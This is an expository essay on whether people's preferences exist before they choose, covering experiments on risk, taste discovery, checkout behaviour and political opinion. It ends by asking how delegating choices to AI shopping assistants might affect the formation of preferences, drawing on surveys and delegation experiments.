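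Economists have also tested the hypothesis on choices between gambles. In one version of the Allais paradox, many people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four. Under expected utility theory, a person who prefers the sure $3,000 has u(3,000) > 0.8 u(4,000), where u is the value of the money to them. Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25 u(3,000) > 0.2 u(4,000), so the person should also prefer the 25% chance of $3,000.

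Van de Kuilen and Wakker (2006), in *Learning in the Allais Paradox*, found that people's choices moved towards expected utility theory when they could learn from both thought and experience, and less so when they could only think. Other experiments have given less support to Plott's view. Around 2000, Sugden and three colleagues found that violations of the theory often persisted after people had repeated experience with real incentives, sometimes in a market.

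Feedback can also change people's choices before they have learned anything from it. *Feedback-induced attitudinal changes in risk preferences* (Nasioulas, Potier and colleagues, 2026) reports seven experiments with 540 people. In the main experiments, people chose between a gamble, such as a 50% chance of 60 points, and a safer option. They made each choice ten times in a row and saw the results in only some of the runs.

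People gambled more when they could see the results. In the first experiment, feedback nearly doubled the odds that they would take the gamble. But it didn't help them choose the option that paid more on average, because they took more bad gambles as well as more good ones.

In the second experiment, the researchers told people before each run whether they would see results. People gambled more when they expected feedback, starting with the first choice, before they had seen any result in that run. Each person did runs with and without feedback in a random order, so anything they had learned about their own taste for risk should have affected both kinds of run.

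Nasioulas and colleagues think people gambled partly out of curiosity, since they could only see a gamble's result by taking it. When the screen also showed the result of the option not taken, the researchers suspect people gambled to avoid the regret of seeing a win they had missed. People also became less likely to repeat a gamble after winning it, although learning from results should have made them more likely to.

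People were told all the odds and prizes in these gambles, so they had little left to discover. Feedback might teach them much more about a food or a job. But researchers who treat any difference between choices made with and without feedback as learning may be measuring curiosity instead.

### Why some tastes stay unknown

People discover their tastes only by trying things. *Preference Discovery* gives the example of one of its authors, who avoided celeriac for years in the belief that it was unpleasant, then tried it and liked it. But trying something new usually means giving up something else. A diner who orders an unfamiliar vegetable goes without a favourite one, and may find the new one horrible.

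*A Theory of Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2025) models people who have fixed tastes but must give something up to learn them. In the model, people learn some of their tastes over time and never learn others. They are least likely to find out whether they like things that are rare, expensive, sold only in large amounts or unappealing at first sight. People who are impatient, cautious, poor or short of time discover less, because they have less to gain from a new favourite or more to lose from a bad guess.

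To test these ideas, Delaney and colleagues invented tastes for their participants, so they would know each person's true tastes and could control the person's guesses about them. In an online game, they gave 646 people a budget to spend on bread and ten made-up fruits over 10 or 20 rounds. Each unit of food cost the same and earned the player points, which the researchers turned into money. Bread was always available and always worth 65 points. Each fruit had a fixed value for each player, between 50 and 80 points, and was available in either a quarter or half of the rounds.

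Players didn't know what the fruits were worth to them. They saw an estimate for each one, which was its true value plus a random error. After they bought one unit of a fruit, they saw its true value for the rest of the game.

Suppose a fruit is really worth 70 points to a player, and the error in the player's guess is a whole number from −25 to 25, all equally likely, so the guess falls between 45 and 95. A player who buys fruit only if it looks better than bread will pass it over when the guess is 65 or lower, which happens in 21 of the 51 cases, or 41%. Since the guess never changes, this player will keep eating bread and lose five points on every unit that could have been fruit.

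A larger error makes this mistake more common. If the error can be as large as 49 either way, the player passes over the same fruit in 45% of cases. For a fruit worth only 60, the larger error raises the chance that it looks better than bread from 39% to 44%, so more players try it and find out that they don't like it. Poor information about options therefore leads people to miss things they would enjoy and try things they won't.

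A more far-sighted player might buy a fruit that looks slightly worse than bread, in case it turns out to be better. Suppose the player guesses that the fruit is worth 50 points, and thinks its true value is equally likely to be any whole number from 25 to 75. Tasting one unit loses 15 points on average, because the player gives up bread worth 65 for fruit worth 50 on average. There is a 10 in 51 chance that the fruit is better than bread, by between one and ten points. Averaged over all 51 possible values, finding this out would add (1 + 2 + … + 10)/51, or about 1.1 points, to each unit the player buys later. Tasting is therefore worthwhile only if the player expects to have room for about 14 more units.

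The table repeats the calculation for other guesses.

| Guess | Average cost of tasting | Average gain on each later unit | Later units needed to make tasting worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5 | 4.1 | 2 |
| 55 | 10 | 2.4 | 5 |
| 50 | 15 | 1.1 | 14 |
| 45 | 20 | 0.3 | 68 |

Players in the game could buy either three or six units a round. With the smaller budget and a fruit that appears a quarter of the time, a player can buy an average of 0.75 units of it a round, and would need about 19 rounds to make up for the loss from tasting a fruit they guess is worth 50. With the larger budget and a fruit that appears half the time, five rounds would be enough. But nobody in a 20-round game should expect to gain from tasting a fruit they guess is worth 45, even though it might be worth 70, so it can be sensible to leave some tastes undiscovered.

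### What players never found out

Players tried a lot of fruit early on and then slowed down. By the end, those with 20 rounds had learned the value of about 87% of the foods, including bread. Half of them had learned every food's value, compared with 16% of players with 10 rounds. As the theory predicts, players were more likely to have tried a fruit if it appeared often, if its guessed value was high and if they had more to spend. Contrary to the theory, players with longer games tried less fruit in the first round than players with shorter games, even though they had more to gain from early experiments.

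The players also became too pessimistic. At the start, their guesses were right on average, because they were as likely to guess too high as too low. But players tended to buy the fruits they overrated and learn their real value, while they left alone the fruits they underrated and went on underrating them. By the end of the 20-round games, players undervalued the fruits they had never tried by an average of 15 points. In the example of the fruit worth 70, players who pass it over guess 55 on average, which is also 15 points too low.

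Players lost fewer points through poor choices as they played, but they still lost some. Those with 10 rounds earned 91% of the points available to them in their last round, and those with 20 earned 95%. Undiscovered tastes explain only part of the remaining loss, because in about a fifth of all choices over the whole game, players bought a food when they already knew that another one on offer was worth more to them. Still, only 58% of the players with 20 rounds had tried every fruit that was better than bread for them. About a third had tried every fruit that looked better than bread but had missed at least one that really was better, so their beliefs gave them no immediate reason to try it.

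The researchers fixed each player's tastes in advance, so their results show how much people can miss if real tastes are fixed, but not whether they are. Outside the game, trying a food once is a less reliable guide than a number on a screen, and people can forget what they liked. But they can also ask a friend, smell the food first or try to imagine eating it.

### Stable choices without known tastes

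Three-quarters of the players with 20 rounds bought no new fruit in the last five. Players chose fairly consistently in those rounds, but that doesn't show that they knew what they liked. A player who bought bread every time might have tried all ten fruits and found bread best, or might have been put off by ten bad guesses.

Both players would show the usual signs of a settled preference. But the second player's settled preference would rest on ten mistaken beliefs, and one bite of the right fruit might change it. Economists who find that people's choices are stable for many years sometimes infer that those people had nothing left to discover. Delaney and colleagues point out that people who stop trying new things also stop learning, so their choices will look stable whether or not they know their tastes.

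The problem is probably worse for large decisions. People can't try a career or a marriage in small amounts, and most sample very few houses before they buy one. With some choices, such as donating to a distant charity, people learn little about how good the choice was even after making it.

The fruit game also shows that discovery depends on trying things more than on choosing them. If the computer had forced a player to eat each fruit once, the player would have learned every value without making any decisions. The celeriac eater might never have eaten celeriac if nobody had induced her to try it. So people who delegate their choices could discover more of their tastes than they would alone if whoever chooses for them brings them unfamiliar things, and fewer if they keep getting what they had last time.

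### Learning at the checkout

People may learn something about their preferences by nearly buying a product, without using it. In *Do I Really Want to Buy This?*, Klein, Walsh and Zhang (2025) studied 1.7 million people who looked at smartphones on a Central Asian shopping site over seven months. The site had no shopping basket, and its checkout page repeated the price, delivery terms and other details shoppers had already seen. Even so, in 59% of cases people who reached the checkout didn't go straight on to pay.

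Many of them later took another phone to the checkout, and on average it was cheaper. The same happened among people who had looked at all of these phones before their first checkout, so they hadn't simply come across a better deal. The phones' memory and storage showed no similar trend once the researchers allowed for price. Klein and colleagues conclude that people mostly compare features while they browse, and find out how much they mind spending the money when they are about to pay.

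The researchers built this into a model in which each visit to the checkout gives shoppers a signal about how much price really matters to them:

new belief = old belief + k × (signal − old belief)

The number k, between 0 and 1, is larger when shoppers trust the signal more. According to the model's estimates, shoppers at first underestimate their own price sensitivity by about 30%, and by 19% after two checkouts. Klein and colleagues also used the model to simulate a one-click purchase button. In the simulation, the button raised the site's revenue, but once more than half of shoppers used it, the average buyer got 5% to 9% less value from the purchase.

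This formula has the same structure as the one for the vinegar drinkers, who moved towards whatever price their group had happened to set. Klein and colleagues assume that their shoppers are moving towards a true sensitivity to price, but the sales records alone can't confirm this. The checkout page might instead make the price stand out briefly, so that it matters more than it did before or will once the buyer owns the phone. Klein and colleagues mention research on the "pain of paying", which would have this effect. If that is all that happens, the checkout is another case where the way a choice is presented changes what people choose, and a shopper who settles for the cheaper phone could regret it for years. Researchers could test this by asking buyers some months later whether they wished they had spent more or less.

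Shoppers may also leave the checkout to compare prices on another site. The model allows for people who give up and go elsewhere, but it includes no data on what they found there.

### Experiences that change the person who has them

The fruit players had a guess about each fruit, knew roughly how wrong it could be, and kept the same tastes after a bite. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that none of these three conditions holds for some of life's largest decisions.

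Paul describes two ways an experience can transform someone. It can teach them what something is like when they could not have learned this any other way. Someone who has never eaten durian, a strong-smelling fruit, can read any number of descriptions without knowing how it tastes. An experience can also change what a person cares about. Having a first child often does both, and so would becoming a vampire, which is Paul's best-known example.

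In standard decision theory, a person assigns a value to each possible outcome, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results. Paul objects that people who want to choose by what their lives would be like cannot do this for a transformative experience, because they don't know what the outcome would be like for them and so can't assign it a value. Even if they could, it would be unclear whether to use their values from before the experience or after it. A person who now cares most about work and travel may become a parent who cares most about the child, and would then judge the same life differently.

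One reply is that people can ask others who have had the experience. Paul's vampires all say that they love their new lives and would never go back. But they might say so because becoming a vampire changed what they enjoy, so their answers are of limited help to someone who likes sunlight and is disgusted by the idea of drinking blood. Surveys of parents have a similar problem, and they describe the average parent, who may be quite unlike the person deciding whether to have a child.

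Paul's argument does not apply to every new experience. Nobody needs to be bitten by a shark to know that it would be bad. People can also choose for reasons other than what an experience would feel like, such as a duty to their family or a wish to do good. In other cases, Paul suggests that people ask whether they want to find out what the new life is like and who they would become. They can know whether they want to find out before they choose, even if they don't know whether they would enjoy the new life.

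Cases like these are also hard to fit into Plott's hypothesis. If a woman who never wanted children has one and is delighted, she may have discovered a love of parenthood she always had, or she may equally have acquired it in the months after the birth. She can't go back and check which happened, and if she had stayed childless, she might have been just as sure that she had made the right choice.

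## What people want before they choose

The woman who turned out to love parenthood can't check whether she had that love before the birth, but many wants are easier to investigate. Whether a want exists before a choice depends on the kind of want. People get thirsty whether or not anyone offers them a choice of drinks. But someone who has never had to choose between a bigger kitchen and a shorter commute may have no view on how much of one to give up for the other.

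### Wants as tendencies

Many philosophers treat a desire as a disposition, meaning a tendency to act or feel in certain ways in certain circumstances. A wine glass in a cupboard is fragile because it would break if someone dropped it. Similarly, a man who is asleep can want his daughter to do well at school, because good marks would please him, bad ones would worry him, and he would help with her homework if she asked. He can want this even if he has never asked himself whether he does.

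Almost any behaviour reveals some tendency. The student who chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot was disposed to do both before the experiment began. If every tendency to give an answer counts as a preference, he had two opposite preferences, and no experiment could find someone who had none.

The philosopher C. B. Martin described a similar problem for dispositions in general in 1994. He imagined a dead electrical wire with a device that makes it live whenever something touches it. Anyone who touches the wire gets a shock, even though the wire was not live beforehand. Similarly, someone who would always say yes to a survey question may have had no view until they heard it.

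A want that existed beforehand should therefore show up in more than one way, as the father's does, and survive changes in the wording of the question or in the number a person has just seen. It doesn't have to last, since someone who is hungry at noon and full at one o'clock still wanted lunch at noon.

### Bodily drives and aversions

A bodily want clearly exists before any choice if an animal or person reacts to something they have had no chance to learn about or choose. In the 1970s Jacob Steiner put drops of liquid on the tongues of newborn babies who had not yet been fed. The babies relaxed their faces when the liquid was sweet and grimaced when it was bitter.

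In a 2013 study, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge taught rats that when a certain lever appeared, they would get a squirt of disgustingly salty water. The rats kept away from the lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that made their bodies short of salt, which had never happened to them before. The next time the lever appeared, the rats went up to it and nibbled it, before they had tasted any salt in their new state. Nothing in their experience had taught them to like the lever.

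Drives like these don't determine many specific preferences. Thirst makes a person want a drink, but it doesn't determine whether they prefer tea or lemonade. Some aversions also come from experience. One bout of food poisoning can put someone off prawns for years, whether they ordered the prawns or a host served them.

### General values and attitudes to risk

If general values exist before particular choices, people should keep roughly the same priorities for years and act on them. Psychologists often measure values with questionnaires developed by Shalom Schwartz, which ask how much things like security, achievement and helping others matter to a person. Studies that follow adults over several years generally find that people who cared more than others about security at the start still do at the end.

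But a stable value may give little guidance on what to buy. Kivetz and colleagues suggest that people have lasting dispositions towards broad qualities such as comfort or speed, and translate them into preferences about products when they choose. Someone may always have wanted a faster computer without having any view on how many processor cores it should have or how much to pay for the extra speed.

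The evidence on people's attitudes to risk is more detailed. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data on 358 measures of risk preference from 33 long-running surveys covering 579,114 people. They estimated the reliability of these measures, which is the share of the differences between people that is not random error. If the same people answered twice in quick succession, their two sets of answers would correlate at about this level.

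| Kind of measure | Example | Reliability (95% interval) | Average correlation between measures of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people say about themselves | How willing they are to take risks | 0.61 (0.52 to 0.70) | 0.41 |
| How often they do risky things | Number of alcoholic drinks in the past week | 0.60 (0.42 to 0.78) | 0.21 |
| What they choose in set tasks | Choices between lotteries | 0.25 (0.17 to 0.34) | 0.20 |

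The correlations fell as the gap between surveys grew, especially for the first two kinds of measure. They also show only whether people kept their place relative to others, so if everyone became more cautious by the same amount, the correlation would still be perfect.

Reliability varied widely around the averages. It was 0.91 (0.85 to 0.96) for measures of how often people smoked, but 0.18 (0.06 to 0.31) for measures of how often they took ethical risks. People may keep smoking because they are addicted, so even a stable answer may not reflect a stable taste for risk.

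Different kinds of measures hardly agreed, with average correlations of about 0.1 or less. So people who say they love taking risks are only slightly more likely than others to pick risky lotteries. Unreliable measures explain little of this disagreement. Bagaïni and colleagues suggest that the measures may capture different things. Someone needs a car to drive dangerously, for instance, and a lottery task partly tests how good people are with numbers. People seem to draw on something lasting when they describe themselves, but it is doubtful that a single attitude to risk explains their bets, drinking and careers.

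*How people know their risk preference* (Arslan, Brümmer and colleagues, 2020) asked 3,493 people in Germany to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 and then explain their answer. People mostly wrote about things like investments, moving house, changing jobs and cycling in traffic. Among those who mentioned an identifiable risk, 53% clearly described risks they had taken, and only 2% described risks they had avoided. Other people read these explanations and guessed the writers' ratings. The guesses correlated with the real ratings at 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.31).

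Arslan and colleagues conclude that people seem to infer their attitude to risk from what they remember doing. If so, a person can work out an answer on the spot and still give much the same answer next year, because they will probably remember the same events, such as moving house or changing jobs. The evidence is not conclusive, because people rated themselves before explaining their ratings and may have looked for memories that fitted the number they had already picked.

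Chater, Johansson and Hall (2011) argue in *The Non-Existence of Risk Attitude* that people have no general attitude to risk, and that their past choices directly shape their new risky choices. On this view, someone deciding whether to eat unpasteurised cheese might think of other risky foods they have eaten, while someone considering a hedge fund might think of their last investment. This would explain why different kinds of measure agree so poorly. The view less easily explains the correlation of 0.41 between people's various descriptions of their own willingness to take risks, although people may simply like to describe themselves consistently.

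### Tastes for familiar kinds of thing

Someone who already has a taste for a kind of thing should react similarly to new examples of it, wherever they come across them. A walker who has worn out three pairs of leather boots can probably predict fairly well whether she will like a fourth. People's feature ratings also drifted back between decisions, which suggests they have a baseline taste.

Simonson goes further and claims that people can have a preference for something they have never come across. He defines inherent preferences as stable components or dispositions that are in a person for a long time, "even before being tested". They can lie dormant until the person encounters the right object, which may not have been invented yet. His example is the Nintendo Wii, a games console that players control by waving a remote. Kivetz and colleagues think it more likely that people already had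 a taste for lifelike games, which became a preference for the remote once they encountered it.

Kivetz and colleagues do agree with Simonson that preferences may be more stable while people use a product or afterwards. They cite a 2005 study by Debora Thompson and colleagues, who found that people wanted products with many features before using them but cared more about ease of use afterwards. Laboratory studies that end when people choose would miss this change.

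Context still has an influence when people use a product, however. Bettman, Luce and Payne point out in *Preference construction and preference stability* that it can affect how much people enjoy something as well as how much they expect to enjoy it. Someone may find a pillow more comfortable because they believe it is full of expensive down. Whether people discover that they like a pillow could therefore depend partly on the shop. Kivetz and colleagues suggest this may have happened to Simonson with a pillow he liked very much.

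### Rankings of particular options

To show that someone already ranked one option above another, researchers need evidence of the ranking from before the choice. Sharot, De Martino and Dolan, in *How Choice Reveals and Shapes Expected Hedonic Outcome* (2009), looked for it in the brain. Thirteen people lay in a scanner and did the rating task from the blind-choice experiment, with six seconds to imagine a holiday in each destination. They did not know they would later have to choose between the destinations. Afterwards they made 40 choices, about two-thirds of them between places they had rated the same.

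The researchers then went back to the first scans and looked at the caudate nucleus, a brain region that responds to expected rewards. It had been more active when people imagined the destinations they later chose than when they imagined the equally rated ones they later rejected. So these choices were probably not arbitrary. Most likely, people already liked the chosen destinations slightly more but the ratings didn't show it, as can also happen in Brehm's experiment. They may even have been aware of the difference.

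The study was small, and none of the choices led to a real holiday. It found an average difference in brain activity but did not test how often a scan could predict a single choice. It also scanned people while they imagined each holiday, so Sharot and colleagues could not tell whether the activity came from the pleasure of imagining a beach or from an expectation about the real trip. Someone might have started to favour Greece during those six seconds because a pleasant picture came to mind, and remembered it when choosing. Their preference would have existed before the choice, but it would have formed during the experiment.

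Political surveys provide the best-known evidence that people can answer a question without having a view. *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business. On a typical issue of this sort, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 expected from guessing alone. Answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart, but they should have matched less well if people had been slowly changing their minds.

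Converse suggested that on the question about power and housing, some people had a fixed opinion and the rest answered as if by tossing a coin. If g is the share who guess, the share who take the same side twice is:

(1 − g) + g/2 = 1 − g/2

For 13 people in 20 this is 0.65, so g is 0.7 and only 30% have a real opinion. Converse then tested the idea with the third interview. If it was right, anyone who had switched sides between the first two interviews must have been guessing, so their third answer should be unrelated to their second. Those who had not switched would include both people with real opinions and guessers who happened to give the same answer twice, so their second and third answers should match more often. The results for this question fitted both predictions very closely, but those for other questions fitted less well.

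This is weaker evidence for guessing than it looks. Suppose instead that everyone leans one way, and gives the answer they lean towards 77% of the time. The third interview can't tell the two cases apart:

| | 30% have an opinion and 70% guess | Everyone leans one way and answers accordingly 77% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Take the same side in the first two interviews | 65% | 65% |
| Of those, repeat that answer in the third | 73% | 73% |
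| Of those who switched, repeat their second answer in the third | 50% | 50% |

A fourth interview would help only a little. About 39% of people in the first case and 36% in the second would give the same answer all four times.

Other political scientists have defended something like the second case. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that much of the instability came from vague questions rather than from people lacking attitudes. Pierce and Rose analysed the same interviews in *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* (1974) and rejected the claim that only 20% to 30% of Americans had true attitudes. They argued that a person who has an attitude can still give different answers over time.

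On either account, people's answers to this question poorly predicted their answers two years later. Yet most of them named the same political party each time, and their answers on racial issues such as school integration were also steadier. They had probably thought and talked more about parties and schools than about who should own power stations.

### Chater's case against hidden preferences

In *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), psychologist Nick Chater argues that people have no inner preferences. He says that nobody has ever acted on inner beliefs or desires, and that people make up these motives as they go along. If someone asks him why he took the train to London, he can immediately mention carbon emissions, traffic and parking. But he can explain just as quickly why Anna Karenina, a fictional character who has no mind, jumped under a train.

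*Out with folk psychology, in with what?* (Blackmore and Troscianko, 2018) traces Chater's argument about motives to research on vision. People take in only fragments of a scene, though they feel that they see all of it in detail. In one experiment, some people had to see two alternating pictures of an aeroplane up to 40 times before they noticed that an engine was missing from one of them. The scene seems detailed because people can look again at any part of it. In Chater's view, people similarly feel full of motives because they can come up with one whenever somebody asks.

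Chater also relies on choice blindness. In *Introspection is an illusion created by the brain*, he notes that people sometimes praised a face's earrings when the face they had really picked wore none. This is good evidence that they invented the reason they gave, but it does not show that they had no reason for the original choice, since they might have picked that face for its eyes and been unable to say so.

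People may also have better access to their choices than these experiments suggest. In 2013 Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the card trick, but had an interviewer help people recall the moment of decision in detail before they saw the swapped photograph. People then noticed about 80% of the swaps. But the interview might have helped them remember what the face looked like rather than what they had liked about it.

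Chater thinks people draw on traces of their past thoughts and actions and try to stay in character, so their behavior is not random. He compares the mind to a judge who decides each new case by looking back at earlier ones. Blackmore and Troscianko accept that there are no hidden motives, but complain that the idea of mental depths returns in the second half of his book. There, Chater compares thoughts to drops of water that cut their channels a little deeper each time they run down to the sea. This comparison implies that past thoughts leave something in place before the next one occurs.

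Part of the dispute is therefore about words. Suppose a walker has had wet feet in mesh boots three times and would now buy leather in any shop, however the assistant put the question. Simonson would say she has an inherent preference for leather, or at least for dry feet. A philosopher who treats desires as dispositions would say she wants leather boots. Chater would say she has precedents that will shape her next choice. All three expect her to buy leather, so we can't tell from her purchase which of them is right. They disagree about whether to call a memory that reliably produces a choice a preference.

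Simonson's and Chater's accounts should lead to different predictions when someone has no close precedent for a choice. If Simonson is right, a person's reaction to a new kind of pillow should be much the same whatever they have just seen or thought about. Chater's account suggests that the reaction should depend on which past experiences the shop happens to bring to mind.

Experiments that give people random starting points test this, and the results so far depend on what researchers ask for. Tufano's groups drifted towards different prices for drinking vinegar, which fits Chater's view. But random numbers didn't change how the MBA students ranked two wines or how annoying other students found a noise, and this supports Simonson. The newborn babies are also a problem for Chater, because they had no earlier tastes of sugar to improvise from. He could reply that a grimace is not a desire,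 but then the dispute would again be about what the word "desire" means.

### Chang on hard choices

Suppose a graduate can't decide between training as a lawyer and training as a teacher. She has read about both jobs, tried both and thought hard, and neither seems better. An extra £500 a year for the lawyer doesn't settle the matter, though it should if the two jobs were equally good for her.

The philosopher Ruth Chang uses cases like this to argue that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not equal. According to Chang, the graduate's circumstances and values give her reasons for each career, but those reasons don't settle which one to choose. She can still commit herself to one of them. If she commits to teaching, that gives her a new reason to teach, which may make teaching the better choice for her.

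Critics have two main replies. The first is that one career is better for the graduate and she hasn't found out which, as with the fruit that players never tasted. On this view, the extra £500 doesn't settle her choice because it is small compared with her uncertainty. The second is that people can't create reasons just by deciding to have them, or anyone could justify a foolish choice by committing to it. Chang answers that commitment can create reasons only when the other reasons don't settle the choice.

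Experiments on choice-induced preference change measure whether people like something more after choosing it. Chang's claim is about what people have reason to do, so the experiments can't settle her dispute with these critics. The graduate could commit to teaching and like it no more than before. Her case does show how someone can have firm values and still have no ranking of two careers. On Chang's view, she has no existing preference between them that a better questionnaire could reveal.

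### Which preferences depend most on choosing or trying

Bodily drives depend least on choosing. People don't need to choose food to be hungry, although eating shapes which foods they come to want. General values also seem to last through most individual choices. Someone who values security will probably still value it whether or not they pick their own insurance.

People's tastes for kinds of things depend much more on experience. Hoeffler and Ariely take the middle view that people construct their preferences when a kind of product is new to them and develop more stable ones with experience. As in the fruit game, trying a product matters more than choosing it, since a parent can learn as much from using a stroller that someone else picked.

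Choosing matters most for preferences that trade one good thing against another, such as road safety against money or pay against free time. People often know they want more of both, but the evidence that they already have a rate of exchange is weak. The rate changes with the question, and a person may not need one until they face a choice. Trying the options helps only in part. Someone can find out what a long commute is like by doing it for a month, but they still have to decide how much bigger a kitchen would make up for it.

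Few people get to try out a policy on power stations or see what their own vote achieved, so their views on such political questions probably depend more on thinking and arguing than on choosing or trying. In the hard choices Chang describes, thinking and trying can both fail to settle the choice. A friend could arrange for the graduate to spend a month in a classroom and another in a law office, but if Chang is right, only the graduate could make the commitment that gives her a reason to stay in one of them.

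## What happens to preference formation when an AI chooses

An AI system that orders someone's dinner can pick the dish, but the person still has to eat it, just as the graduate still has to spend the month in a classroom after a friend arranges it. How far delegation stops preferences from forming therefore depends on which parts of choosing the AI takes over and how much those parts help to form preferences.

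### Which steps the person still takes

To choose something, a person finds options, compares them, commits to one, experiences the result and remembers it. Suppose a man wants an AI system to handle his weekday dinners. It could order a dish every evening without asking him, or suggest a dish and wait for his approval. Or he could write instructions once, such as "under £12, no mushrooms, not too spicy", for the AI to follow from then on. The table shows who would do each step in each case.

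| Step | The AI acts alone | The AI proposes and he approves | He writes instructions once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding options | AI | AI | AI |
| Comparing them | AI | Mostly AI, unless he asks for alternatives | He does it once, in general terms, then AI |
| Committing to one | AI | Him | He commits to the rules, AI to each dish |
| Experiencing the result | Him | Him | Him |
| Remembering it | Him | Him | Him |

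He tastes his dinner in every case, so he can still find out that he likes aubergine. If the AI orders dishes he would have passed over, he may find out sooner than he would alone.

If the AI acts alone, though, he never has to decide whether the lamb is worth £4 more than the lentils. He learns what the lentils taste like, but not how much extra he would pay for the lamb. He may also miss out on liking the meal more because he picked it, since people's ratings of holidays did not change detectably when a computer chose for them.

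Approving a suggestion might produce some of that extra liking, as the blind choices between holidays did. Tapping "yes" to the lentils might make him like them a little more, whether or not he looked at the lamb. This is a guess, because the people in that experiment thought the choice was entirely their own.

Writing instructions makes him do much of the thinking at once. He has to ask himself, perhaps for the first time, how much he minds spending and how spicy is too spicy. But he answers before he has eaten most of the meals from which he could have learned what he likes, and the AI then applies his answers for months. He might have got used to chilli by the spring if his instructions had not ruled it out.

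He will remember the meals, but he will have fewer memories of choosing. That could matter because people seem to judge their own attitude to risk largely by the risks they remember taking, and someone whose AI picks all their investments has fewer such memories. People also learn little about their preferences from owning an investment. A person can tell within minutes whether they like a curry, but they may hold a pension for decades, or an insurance policy they never claim on, without learning whether another would have suited them better.

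### How much people delegate now

People currently use AI much more to help them choose than to buy for them. Manic's *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (2026) reports that over half of Black Friday shoppers used AI to help decide what to buy, but AI agents, which can fill a basket and pay, placed only about one order in 6,150. The use of AI in shopping is growing quickly, with AI traffic to American retail sites up 91% from a year earlier, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026).

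Surveys from 2026 show a similar divide between advice and purchases. In Visa's *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index*, 48% of online shoppers had used AI to research their latest purchase. In January, the research company Gartner (2026) asked 322 American consumers what they would let AI do. Practical Ecommerce's *Shoppers Want AI Help Not Control* reports a February Ipsos survey of 1,500 American adults, and Chain Store Age reported a survey by the consultancy Accenture.

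| Survey | What people would let an AI do | Share willing |
|---|---|---|
| Visa | Search for products and compare them | 56% |
| Visa | Use their saved payment details | Under 40% |
| Accenture | Make the final decision within set limits, before they pay | 32% |
| Gartner | Narrow the choice of household supplies | 31% |
| Gartner | Make the purchase decision, in the most popular categories | 11% |
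| Accenture | Shop and pay without them | 9% |
| Ipsos, people born 1997–2012 | Choose and buy without their approval | 27% |
| Ipsos, Generation X and younger baby boomers | Choose and buy without their approval | 4% |

The surveys worded their questions differently, so small differences between their results mean little. They also asked what people would allow, and someone who would let an agent shop alone might use it only occasionally, for items such as dishwasher tablets. This may partly explain why agents' share of orders is so much smaller than the share of people who say they are willing.

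Most of these shoppers are closest to the arrangement in which the AI proposes and the person approves. They have handed over much of the searching and some of the comparing, but they still commit to each purchase themselves, and many double-check the AI's recommendations before buying. Practical Ecommerce cites a survey by the marketing company Omnisend in which 56.4% of Americans said they always or usually do this.

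### Why many people keep choices for themselves

People may keep a choice because they expect to choose better than anyone else would. In *Choosing (not) to choose*, Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026) tested whether people also value choosing for its own sake. They asked 1,422 people online to make ten choices between two lotteries. One lottery stayed the same, while the researchers adjusted the top prize of the other to estimate the prize at which the person would find the two equally good. They then offered the person that pair, so that there was nothing to gain from choosing well, and measured how much the person would pay to choose between them or to have someone else choose.

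If the lotteries are equally good to someone, choosing can't get them a better one, so any money they pay is for the choosing itself. On average, people gave up 5% of the decision's expected value to choose for themselves. But they differed a great deal:

- 53.8% would pay to choose, and gave up 14% of the lottery's expected value on average.
- 19.1% would pay nothing either way.
- 27.1% would pay to have someone else choose, and gave up 9% on average.

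The method depends on finding the point at which a person is indifferent, and people with unsettled preferences may not have a precise one. But about half the participants made highly consistent choices in the first part, and they would pay 5.6% of the expected value to choose, slightly more than the average. Errors in finding the point of indifference therefore probably don't explain the result.

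When people could hand the choice to a coin toss instead of a person, the average payment fell by half, though 46.7% would still pay to choose. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025), in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, found something similar with real AI agents. In two laboratory experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, participants could delegate decisions to an AI agent or a human one. They delegated too little to both, even after the researchers told them that the agents outperformed them, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI.

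People may therefore resist AI agents partly because they dislike giving up control to anyone, not only because they distrust machines. If so, better AI would not remove all of the resistance. These tasks had measurable results, however, so people could know that the agent was better, whereas nobody can show in the same way that an AI is better at knowing which curtains someone would like.

### When people hand choices over

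People give up control more readily when keeping it would require them to think. In *When Decisions Require Consideration, People Give Up Control*, Dykstra, Exley and colleagues (2025) gave people 16 investment problems, such as choosing between a certain $2 and an even chance of $3 or $1.50. Participants could pay 25 cents to have their own choice, or let "Pat" choose for free. Pat was another online worker, not an AI, and participants knew only that Pat tended to make the most common choices.

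The researchers randomly assigned 674 people to different versions of the task. People who had already made a choice in every problem, and whose choice stood if they kept control, let Pat decide 31% of the time. People who were seeing the problems for the first time, and had to choose if they kept control, let Pat decide 55% of the time. People who had already chosen once but had to choose again to keep control let Pat decide 46% of the time.

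Both groups had met the problems before, so the 15-point gap between 31% and 46% comes from having to choose again. Lack of experience accounts for the other 9 points. *When Do Individuals Give Up Agency?* (Dykstra, Exley and Niederle, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, described the overall result differently, saying that people give up control more when they are less determined about what they would choose. It reports the same 31% and 55%, so this is another interpretation of the same finding.

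Further experiments with 2,027 people supported the result. When Pat made unusual choices, people facing the problems for the first time were 17 percentage points less likely to let Pat decide, so they were paying attention to who would choose for them. When giving up control meant getting a random option, people gave it up less often overall, but still more often when they had to think (36%) than when an earlier choice stood (21%). Saving time doesn't seem to explain much of the effect, because the experienced group that had to choose again spent about as long on the study as the group whose earlier choices stood.

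If people treat AI systems as they treated Pat, they will tend to delegate choices they have not yet thought about, where they might otherwise have worked out a preference. But the effort of thinking influenced delegation more than inexperience did, so they would also delegate many choices they had made before. A shopping assistant that offered "same as last time" could let people keep control with little effort, though it would give them less reason to try anything new.

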